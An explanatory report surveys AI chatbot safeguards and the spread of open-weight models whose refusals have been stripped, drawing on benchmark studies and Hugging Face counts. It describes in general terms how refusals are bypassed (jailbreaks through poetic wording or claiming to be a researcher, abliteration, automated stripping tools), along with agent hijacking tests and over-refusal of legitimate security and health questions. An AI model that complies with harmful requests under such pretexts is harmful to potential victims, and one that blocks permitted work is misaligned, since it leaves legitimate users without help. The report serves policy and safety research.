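# The spread of AI chatbots with weaker safety controls

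## What are a chatbot's safety controls, and what makes one less guarded?

An AI chatbot answers written requests by running a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. Without further training, the model will continue almost any text, including a phishing email. Companies that offer chatbots to the public therefore add safeguards, which journalists often call guardrails: trained refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and limits on access. A less-guarded system has fewer or weaker safeguards than the leading closed assistants of the same period, which currently include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

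Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls, and nobody outside gets a copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

### One request through a closed assistant

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that someone had asked Claude to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have modified chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, and concerned its ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The case is hard for safeguards because a grant application looks like ordinary science. A request like this must pass up to five safeguards to get a useful answer.

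The provider's written rules set the standard that the other controls enforce. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to modify or design biological agents to change their transmissibility, which covers the chikungunya proposal. Developers also write rules for the model itself. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides it into hard rules, which no user or business customer can override, and defaults, which they can. A hard rule prohibits help with a bomb. The rule against abuse is a default, so a user who asks the chatbot for a mocking portrait of himself will generally get one. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

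Refusal training teaches a model to follow the rules by declining certain requests. A model may also refuse only in part, discussing a dangerous subject but leaving out the operational detail. The training fails in two ways. Models decline legitimate requests (over-refusal), and they comply with harmful ones when a user finds the right wording (a jailbreak). Some people have got past refusals by writing the request as a poem, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Newer models resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the model before it.

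Filters are meant to catch what refusal training lets through. The usual filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks whether a conversation falls in a forbidden area. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a pair of them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Because an attacker can disguise an answer so that it looks harmless on its own, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added a classifier that judges each answer together with the conversation around it. To save computing power, the newer system runs its most demanding checks only on content that a simpler check has already flagged.

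On Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a classifier flags something, a less capable model usually takes over the conversation and the user sees a notice. A less capable model would probably handle the chikungunya application, because Anthropic diverts virology questions as a class.

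Anthropic deliberately made the filter broad. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology, meaning help beyond what the same person could get from ordinary public sources. The company therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, which sent many people with ordinary health questions to the weaker model. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design.

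Monitoring works over a longer period than filters do, so it can catch messages that look alarming only as part of a series. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for violent content. Automated systems search conversations for warning signs and flag some of them. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, because software often misjudges intent. If they find a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible threat to others. Monitoring can also affect how the model behaves. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

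The remaining safeguard is a limit on who gets access. In some fields, a developer cannot tell from the content of a request whether it is harmful. Breaking into a network, for example, can be a crime or a paid security test, depending on who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic says this is why it is blocking such work on Fable 5 until it can restrict it to people it knows to be legitimate. Several developers now give vetted users a more capable or more permissive version.

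### What remains after a download

Suppose the same person sends the grant application to an open-weight model on a computer at home. There is no account to ban, and no company's filter checks the request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing it. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A licence may still prohibit weapons research, but nobody is in a position to notice a breach.

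Of the five safeguards, only refusal training comes with a downloaded model, because it is part of the weights. The model will also still lack any dangerous knowledge that the developer kept out of its training data. But whoever holds the weights can change them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make them harder to remove. Researchers have found that retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals unintentionally. Some models may have few refusals to remove. When AISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model refused only occasionally, and a few repeat attempts got past those refusals.

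Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and had led it to encourage self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for every copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped distributing it. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

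Many legitimate users want this same independence from the developer. They can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on it not to change or vanish. The same open-weight model can run with or without outside controls, because an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them, can put filters and monitoring back around it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, separates model-level safeguards, which are in the weights, from system-level safeguards, which surround the model. CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers with nothing added. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cautions that the model might behave differently when reached through a commercial host.

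### Five kinds of less-guarded system

Systems become less guarded in different ways, and they vary a good deal in whether anyone can still see or stop what a user does.

| Kind of system | Where it is weaker | Who can watch or cut off a user |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant with permissive rules | Written rules, and the refusals and filters based on them | The provider |
| Open-weight model with thin refusals | Refusal training, with no outside filter on a private machine | Nobody, unless a company hosts it |
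| Stripped model | Refusals, which someone has deliberately taken out | Nobody, unless a company hosts it |
| Subscription service for criminals | Everything, as a selling point | The seller, who profits from the misuse |
| Permissive version for vetted users | Refusals and filters in one professional field | The developer, who knows who the user is |

A stripped model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Its makers usually call it "uncensored", or "abliterated" after one family of methods. Such models have defensible uses. Security researchers need to reproduce attackers' behaviour, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told WYSU that police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

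The services for criminals are harder to describe from outside, and they are not all the same kind of product. Some sellers may run an open-weight model that they or others have tuned for malicious work, and Casper and colleagues cite research that identified such variants. Others may only resell access to a mainstream model, with added instructions meant to get around its refusals. The mainstream provider can still cut off these sellers.

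The table includes vetted versions because they refuse less than the public product does. But unlike a model stripped of its safety controls and run on a laptop, they are supervised, since the developer has checked the user's identity and can withdraw access.

A product can fit more than one row of the table. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells hosted access to models stripped of their built-in refusals and markets them as a tool for cyber defenders. Customers can set their own restrictions through a moderation layer. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it could not reliably confirm that its customers were the professionals a vetted programme would admit.

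### How refusals became easy to remove

The first widely noticed case started from a model that had no refusal training to remove. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, took that open model, GPT-J, and trained it further on millions of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for extremist content. He called the result GPT-4chan, let it post on the same board without telling users it was a machine, and published its weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first restricted the downloads and then disabled them. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the project.

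ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and refusals became a normal feature of chatbots. Some users resented them. In 2023 hobbyists began to publish chat models that they had trained without refusals, building on open weights from larger developers. This took time and some expertise, and they had to repeat the work for each new model.

Removing a chatbot's refusals then became easier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in chat models depends on a small part of their internal workings, and hobbyists soon used the finding to make many "abliterated" models. By September 2025, there were enough altered models for the first large-scale study of them, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face.

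Late in 2025 programmers built tools that automated the removal of safety controls, and the practice became far more popular in the following months. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that anyone with an internet connection and a cheap laptop could now do a job that once required a senior data scientist. The developer of one such tool defends it by arguing that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable for everyone else.

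### Strict on one subject, lax on another

Ranking chatbots on a single scale from guarded to unguarded is misleading for most of them, because developers choose to restrict different things. The scale is roughly fair for models whose safety controls have been removed.

Sexual content is the clearest example. Anthropic prohibits erotic chats and any depiction of sex acts for all users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi's summary of one version of OpenAI's rules, describes three tiers: sexual content involving minors was forbidden without exception, hazardous information was restricted, and erotica and gore were allowed in appropriate contexts. A provider could go further and allow erotica freely while remaining as strict as any other on weapons, which would make it less guarded only on sexual content.

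Whether a chatbot refuses a request can depend on its wording as well as its subject. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws but stated no bad intent. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Part of the gap with the American models may come from the set-up, because CAISI tested them with their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its own refusals. The comparison fairly reflects what users would meet in practice, but it does not isolate how well each developer had trained its model. GLM-5.2 did rather well against published jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed.

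Some evidence suggests that these differences are reflected inside the models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that models represent them in partly distinct ways. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The study also found that all the categories share a core, so it refines the 2024 result without overturning it.

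Outsiders have trouble comparing systems on any of these dimensions. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* observes that hundreds of public benchmarks rank models by ability, but developers mostly measure safety in private, by their own standards, and do not have to publish the results. Government testers such as CAISI and AISI have begun to fill this gap, a few models at a time.

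## How far do the safeguards of current systems differ?

Current systems range from refusing almost all plainly harmful requests to refusing none. *SAGE* (July 2026), a paper on safeguards for high-impact AI, reports that four Claude and Gemini models never complied with a harmful request in its tests. In another test from the same month, a model stripped of its safeguards complied with every harmful request. Most systems fall between these extremes, and their scores depend heavily on how testers word the requests and what they count as a refusal.

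### What testers count

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The compliance rate is the share it fulfils. The two often do not add up to 100%, because a model may answer only part of a question or produce nonsense. It may also warn that a request is dangerous but supply the content anyway, which some testers call hedged compliance. Software that looks only for the wording of a refusal would count such an answer as safe.

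Researchers count these in-between answers differently. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University counts partial help as compliance and groups nonsense with refusals. CAISI counts only full answers as compliance. It would probably report a lower compliance rate for the same answers, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

Most studies produce too many answers for people to read, so they use another AI model as the grader. Sokhansanj judged by hand whether each of 300 answers complied, then checked how often five AI graders agreed with those judgments. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed 99.7% of the time, but Meta's Llama 3.3 agreed only 68.3% of the time. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 for the published results, so grading errors in them are probably small, although the standard was one person's judgment. A study that relied on a weaker grader without checking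 it could report badly wrong results.

An answer can also comply with a request without being useful, so CAISI gives each answer a second score for detail, based on how many of the keywords relevant to the request it contains. That is how CAISI could tell that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers worse. But CAISI's biology test does not check accuracy, so a wrong answer scores as well as an equally detailed right one.

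Uplift is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to measure. One method is a trial that compares the performance of people who have a model with that of a control group who do not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such trials, including one in which the people with a model were about four times as accurate as the control group. Developers often keep the details of misuse tests secret, which may stop dangerous information from spreading but also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the tests or comparing results across developers.

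A high refusal rate does not prove that a system is safe. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the four models that complied with no harmful requests in *SAGE*. Yet the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that bypass refusals for many different requests, in Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The results don't conflict, because *SAGE* scored answers to its own set of requests, while Far.ai searched for ways past the safeguards, as a determined attacker would.

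Many tests that measure how often models refuse harmful requests don't check whether they also refuse legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades models on several kinds of serious risk, includes a set of legitimate security questions to detect over-refusal.

### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

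The broadest recent comparison concerns terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, ran the first version of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The models ranged from small ones to large flagships and came from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

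The test was deliberately easy for the models. Each prompt was a single written question, and the testers did not follow up, try a jailbreak or ask again after a refusal. They wrote three versions of each request, in which the user either openly wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

The models refused fully in 57% of cases. The next most common response, at 15%, was hedged compliance. In those cases, training had taught the model to recognise a harmful request but not to withhold the answer.

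Tech Against Terrorism measured uplift by comparing each model's answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a comparable time. Software ran the searches, and graders judged how much the model's answer added. Almost a third of all answers gave meaningful help beyond the search results, or roughly three in four of the 43% that were not full refusals. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. A single answer is a low threshold, but it may be enough to matter for weapons of this kind.

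When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Tech Against Terrorism considers this a structural weakness, because developers train models both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, and those aims conflict when a user claims to be a researcher.

Some of that rise may be reasonable, because real researchers do ask about terrorism. The pilot treated every prompt as harmful whatever reason the user gave, so its results cannot distinguish models that are too easily deceived from models that serve researchers well. But a chatbot usually cannot check whether the stated reason is true, and a person planning an attack has a strong motive to lie. A refusal rate based on openly malicious prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot responds when a user lies.

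Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but they complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security (how a group avoids detection), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. Another likely reason is that refusing all requests for advice on avoiding surveillance would block many innocent uses.

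Tech Against Terrorism describes all its figures as lower bounds. This is reasonable in that a user who rephrased a question or kept pushing would probably get more out of the models. But the figures may not be lower bounds for terrorist misuse as a whole, because the pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed, and models might do better or worse on the rest. The pilot also used only text. *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models with images as well as text, and found that a model's results depended on the medium, the language and the design of the test.

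The overall averages cover 27 models, including two that had been stripped of their safeguards and complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving those two out would raise the full-refusal rate from 57% to about 61%, if every model received the same number of prompts.

### Does it matter whether the weights are public?

The pilot found no safety divide between closed and open-weight models. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. MiniMax, from China, was close behind.

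This is good evidence that a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse well, but weaker evidence about how open and closed models compare in general. The pilot included only four closed models, and with roughly 90 answers per model, chance could move a score by about ten percentage points either way. The Falcon3 models are also small by current standards, so they may have scored well partly because they contain less knowledge that could be dangerous.

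Other comparisons also suggest that safeguards depend more on the developer than on whether the weights are public. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* assesses models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, for mass manipulation, and for loss of human control over AI. Its overall grades range from B+ to F+. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about level with its closed GPT-5.6 Sol, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored lower than both. The dashboard can show a model's worst result as well as its average, which is useful because an attacker needs only one weak spot.

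The leading closed assistants differ little in how safely they respond to direct harmful requests. The four GPT models in *SAGE* scored between 0.967 and 0.988 out of 1 for safety on such requests, with the more recent GPT-5.5 scoring lowest. After correcting for the number of comparisons, *SAGE* found no statistically reliable difference between either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 and any Claude or Gemini model it tested against them. It gave no overall score to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two of Anthropic's more capable models, because it had no graded answers from them in one area of risk.

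All these results describe models as their developers released them. People use a closed model in that form, at least until the developer changes it, but users can alter open-weight models, and the scores apply only to unaltered copies.

### GLM-5.2 under two testers

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The AI safety nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and The Next Web reported the findings. The two testers seem at first to disagree about whether the model refuses cyber requests.

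| Tester | What GLM-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | Ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose | Refused none |
| CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models, less than other Chinese models |
| CAISI | Emails, calendar entries and documents containing an attacker's hidden instructions | Known public attacks never succeeded |
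| SaferAI | Offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses | Refused none |

The most likely explanation is how the tasks were worded. SaferAI's tasks probably resembled CAISI's exploit-building tasks, which give the model a technical job with no sign of harmful intent. If so, GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on the intent the user states, which fits the pattern Tech Against Terrorism found across many models.

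The exploit-building result is the more worrying of CAISI's two cyber findings. Each task gave the model up to 300 messages to build a working exploit, and CAISI recorded how far it got before it refused or a filter stopped it. An attacker would find this extended work more useful than an answer to a single question, and could ask for it without stating a criminal purpose.

For comparison, SaferAI ran the cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, but could not finish it because the model refused so consistently. That is strong evidence of a difference in safeguards, but the same refusals would also get in the way of a legitimate security tester.

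GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads while working for someone else. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI then used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the American closed models. This resistance protects GLM-5.2's users from third parties but doesn't stop users from misusing the model themselves.

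According to CAISI, Z.ai published no safeguard test results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders cannot compare CAISI's findings with the developer's. CAISI regards its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the model with its refusals intact.

### What happens when someone removes the refusals

Sokhansanj tested 50 unsafe requests on 20 modified models and on five models that still had their original training. The requests covered topics such as election disinformation, criminal instructions and evading regulation, and nearly all were simple questions with no jailbreak. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%.

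A DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen raised the average for the five unmodified models. It complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. All of the models were small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware, so neither percentage describes the leading assistants. Some requests tested rules particular to the European Union or China. The unmodified models complied unusually often with requests testing a few of the Chinese rules, such as those on social stability, and some of those answers would be acceptable outside China.

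Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to explain. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as designing phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. The modified models varied, and some still refused a fair number of requests, so a model labelled "uncensored" will not necessarily answer everything. The two models with safeguards removed in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot complied more often than Sokhansanj's average, but two models are too few to show that newer ones comply more.

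A model's size made little difference to its willingness. One modified model with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones. But the danger does grow with size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared how much dangerous ability models showed with and without their safeguards. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters on biochemical and cyber tasks, and the gap widened as the models got larger. If a small and a large model without safeguards both agree to the same request, the large one is more likely to give an answer that works.

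It is less clear how much ability a model loses when someone removes its refusals. In Sokhansanj's study, about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models returned no errors. Sokhansanj concludes that users can get a compliant model without giving up ability. The study's fifty unsafe requests are weak evidence for this, because they do not test whether a model can still write software or solve a hard problem. Some models with their refusals removed do perform measurably worse than the originals.

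### Fraud, misinformation and bias

These tests focus mainly on weapons and hacking, but ordinary models are weaker on misinformation. The unmodified models that Sokhansanj tested refused almost every request for harmful instructions, yet complied with about 30% of the misinformation requests based on European rules. This is understandable because a misleading political message can look much like an ordinary one, whereas a phishing script has an obvious victim. A model that refused every borderline request would be of little use for writing about politics.

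Removing a model's refusals raised compliance in every category, but least for bias and stereotyping. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who modify models may put less effort into that category. If so, their priorities affect what a modified model will do, even though nobody supervises it afterwards.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* also includes a test of national bias and requests for harmful social and political content drawn from 34 countries and two centuries. A developer could do well on weapons tests and poorly on these, and an overall grade would hide the difference.

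### The testers' own interests

Almost everyone who runs these tests has a stake in the results. Tech Against Terrorism argues that specialists should build public safety benchmarks, and it has built one. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". CAISI belongs to the US government and compares Chinese models with those of American companies. Anthropic has tested a competitor's model against its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple attacks often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but never past Claude's.

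These interests are a reason to check the testers' methods, and some make this easier than others. Sokhansanj published the prompts, answers and grades, so anyone can repeat the analysis. CAISI keeps its safeguard questions private but describes its set-up in detail.

Some of the findings also differ from what the testers might have preferred. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and Tech Against Terrorism, which warns strongly about open weights, ranked an open-weight model alongside Claude. CAISI and SaferAI both found that GLM-5.2 will carry out offensive cyber tasks, so that finding is better supported than most.

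## How many stripped models are there, and how do they reach users?

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The company searched Hugging Face for English, Chinese and Japanese words that suggest a model doesn't refuse requests, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories, pages that usually hold one model's files each. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

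No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so its error rate is unknown and the totals are estimates. The search also missed private collections and most other hosting sites.

### From an altered model to an application

First, a producer takes an open-weight model and removes its refusals. The result may be too large for an ordinary computer, so a redistributor compresses it, usually by storing each of the model's numbers less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per number, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that modified models most often had about 8 billion parameters. A mid-range gaming graphics card can run a model of that size even uncompressed.

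The redistributor uploads the smaller version under a separate account, often in several file formats for different kinds of computer. Some versions also appear in a registry, a catalogue tied to a program that can download and start a model with a single command. Software developers then build applications that use these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. 10a Labs classed a quarter of all the applications as explicitly malicious. About 110 of them connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a stripped model by messaging a bot, without installing anything.

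Copying can also remove a barrier to access. Some developers require people to log in and get permission before downloading a model, but Sokhansanj points out that a third party who republishes it does not have to impose those requirements.

Most of the tools and services that distribute stripped models also serve ordinary open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of Hugging Face's full download history, describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. One such group received 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. People who compress stripped models are mostly doing what the wider community does with any popular release.

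### A few accounts make most of the copies

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute, and 10a Labs found no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take what producers have made public. Most producers (61%) published a single stripped model.

Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes public requests, with roughly 3,000 discussions so far, and automates much of the work. The second-largest seems to find stripped models by searching their descriptions for telltale words. A student runs the third, where stripped models are a small part of a collection of more than 26,000. The student claims to belong to the team behind the largest account, so the three accounts may belong to only two groups.

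The originals have about 2.4 copies each on average, but the copies are spread unevenly. One producer's 192 models have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and a single deletion would remove any such model from public view.

Popular models are much harder to remove. If Hugging Face deletes the producer's page, copies remain under other accounts and in other formats, some of them in registries that Hugging Face does not control. 10a Labs says redistribution is why the whole supply persists. Its example is the second-largest redistributor, whose account and models all disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. 10a Labs states that the 936 copies still exist elsewhere, but the example is weakened because it does not report how many it found.

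*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of persistence. The researchers identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, looked for them on five other hosting sites, and found 3,826, or 33%. One large Chinese site had 1,670, although Sokhansanj reports that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. The list included some models that nobody had stripped, so the share for stripped models alone could differ somewhat.

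### Automation and the jump in output

One of the tools that automate the removal of refusals came out in November 2025. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. People who used the tool were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of them published only one, compared with 69–75% of those who retrained models by hand.

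The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made in other or unidentified ways, well above the old average of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how they were made. Output may also have been rising already, in which case the 22-month average understates the level in October 2025. However, Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in the months before September 2025, apparently because developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify.

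Producers have also moved on to bigger models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a range that suits laptops and home graphics cards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by November 2026 one uploader was offering altered versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, two of the stronger Chinese open-weight models. The uploader claimed that one of them refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The largest models still need rented servers or expensive hardware, so most casual users can't easily run them.

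### Why application building rose first

Developers were creating about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025 rather than after November, which suggests that a shortage of stripped models had not been holding developers back. 10a Labs links the acceleration to the growth of one registry, which 43% of the applications mention in their documentation. Only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

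The timing alone is modest evidence, because 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ordinary AI applications, which may have been growing in number just as fast. The registry is also popular with people who run unmodified models, so developers might mention it whichever model they chose.

Making one stripped model easier to install would probably affect a typical user more than uploading another thousand. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, although developers had thousands of alternatives. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the registry offering the family by default, which lets developers add it to a program with one command. By contrast, the producer with the most-copied models supplies only 109 applications, though these include some of the most popular. Developers already had more stripped models than they were using when production jumped in November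 2025.

Most of the applications have small audiences. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each.

### The shift to Chinese base models

In the first quarter of 2024, models from Chinese developers were the starting point for 1% of new repositories in the 10a Labs data. Their share reached 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the Chinese-origin total. Over the whole period, more repositories started from Western models (57%) than Chinese ones (38%), and Meta's Llama was the most common Western model.

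10a Labs argues that producers use Qwen because it is widely available, not because they prefer Chinese models. As evidence, it notes that one leading producer takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two others take 83% and 69% from Western ones. If producers generally preferred Chinese models, all three should have favored them.

Downloads across the whole platform also shifted toward Chinese models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that, among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Over the platform's whole history, the United States led by 27.5% to 6.3%. These figures include image and speech models, but they support the view that people strip whichever models are popular at the time.

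Individual producers' choices still affect the Chinese share, because it counts copies as well as originals. The producer who favours Chinese models is also the most copied. If the copies divide between Chinese and Western models in the same proportion as this producer's originals, the originals and copies together make up about a quarter of all Chinese-origin repositories.

Producers may care about more than a model's availability. Sokhansanj also found that Qwen's share of modified models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% after, and credits Qwen's skill in many languages and its good instructions for further training. Over the same period, Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, even though Microsoft kept releasing new ones. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove. This is a guess based on market share, without a direct test, but it is a reason to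 doubt that producers modify every available model equally.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of stripped models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. They differ mostly because researchers searched for different things and made different choices about whether to count copies. The table also includes counts from two news articles, Stokel-Walker's and NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

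| Source | Count | Period or date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories | To September 2025 | Originals and copies that match a list of words, including "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models | To July 2025 | Originals, copies and models that never had safety training |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 repositories | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets |
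| NPR | Over 6,000 models | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" |
| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 models | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags for missing safeguards |

Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". The last term probably brought in models adapted for fiction without any attempt to remove every refusal. The search also missed any stripped model whose maker did not advertise it as one.

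Lin and colleagues tried to solve that second problem. They mapped which models derived from which others and what data their makers had trained them on, then trained software to infer from those links whether a model was uncensored. The software could flag a model with an innocent description if, for example, its maker had trained it on a collection of harmful text. The researchers tested 84 of the flagged models and judged all of them uncensored.

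But their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had them. Their list therefore includes models that may well answer harmful questions but were never stripped. The most downloaded model on the list is an early one from the French company Mistral that had no safety training to remove. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, is also on the list.

Compressed copies explain even more of the gap, making up 8,647 of the 11,598 models on this list, or about three-quarters. Lin and colleagues attribute 1,620 models to training on uncensored data and 548 to abliteration, about 2,170 in total. If 10a Labs' count of originals grew by 89 a month, it would have reached about 1,960 by the end of October 2025. The periods and definitions do not match exactly, but both studies suggest that people had made roughly two thousand distinct alterations by the second half of 2025.

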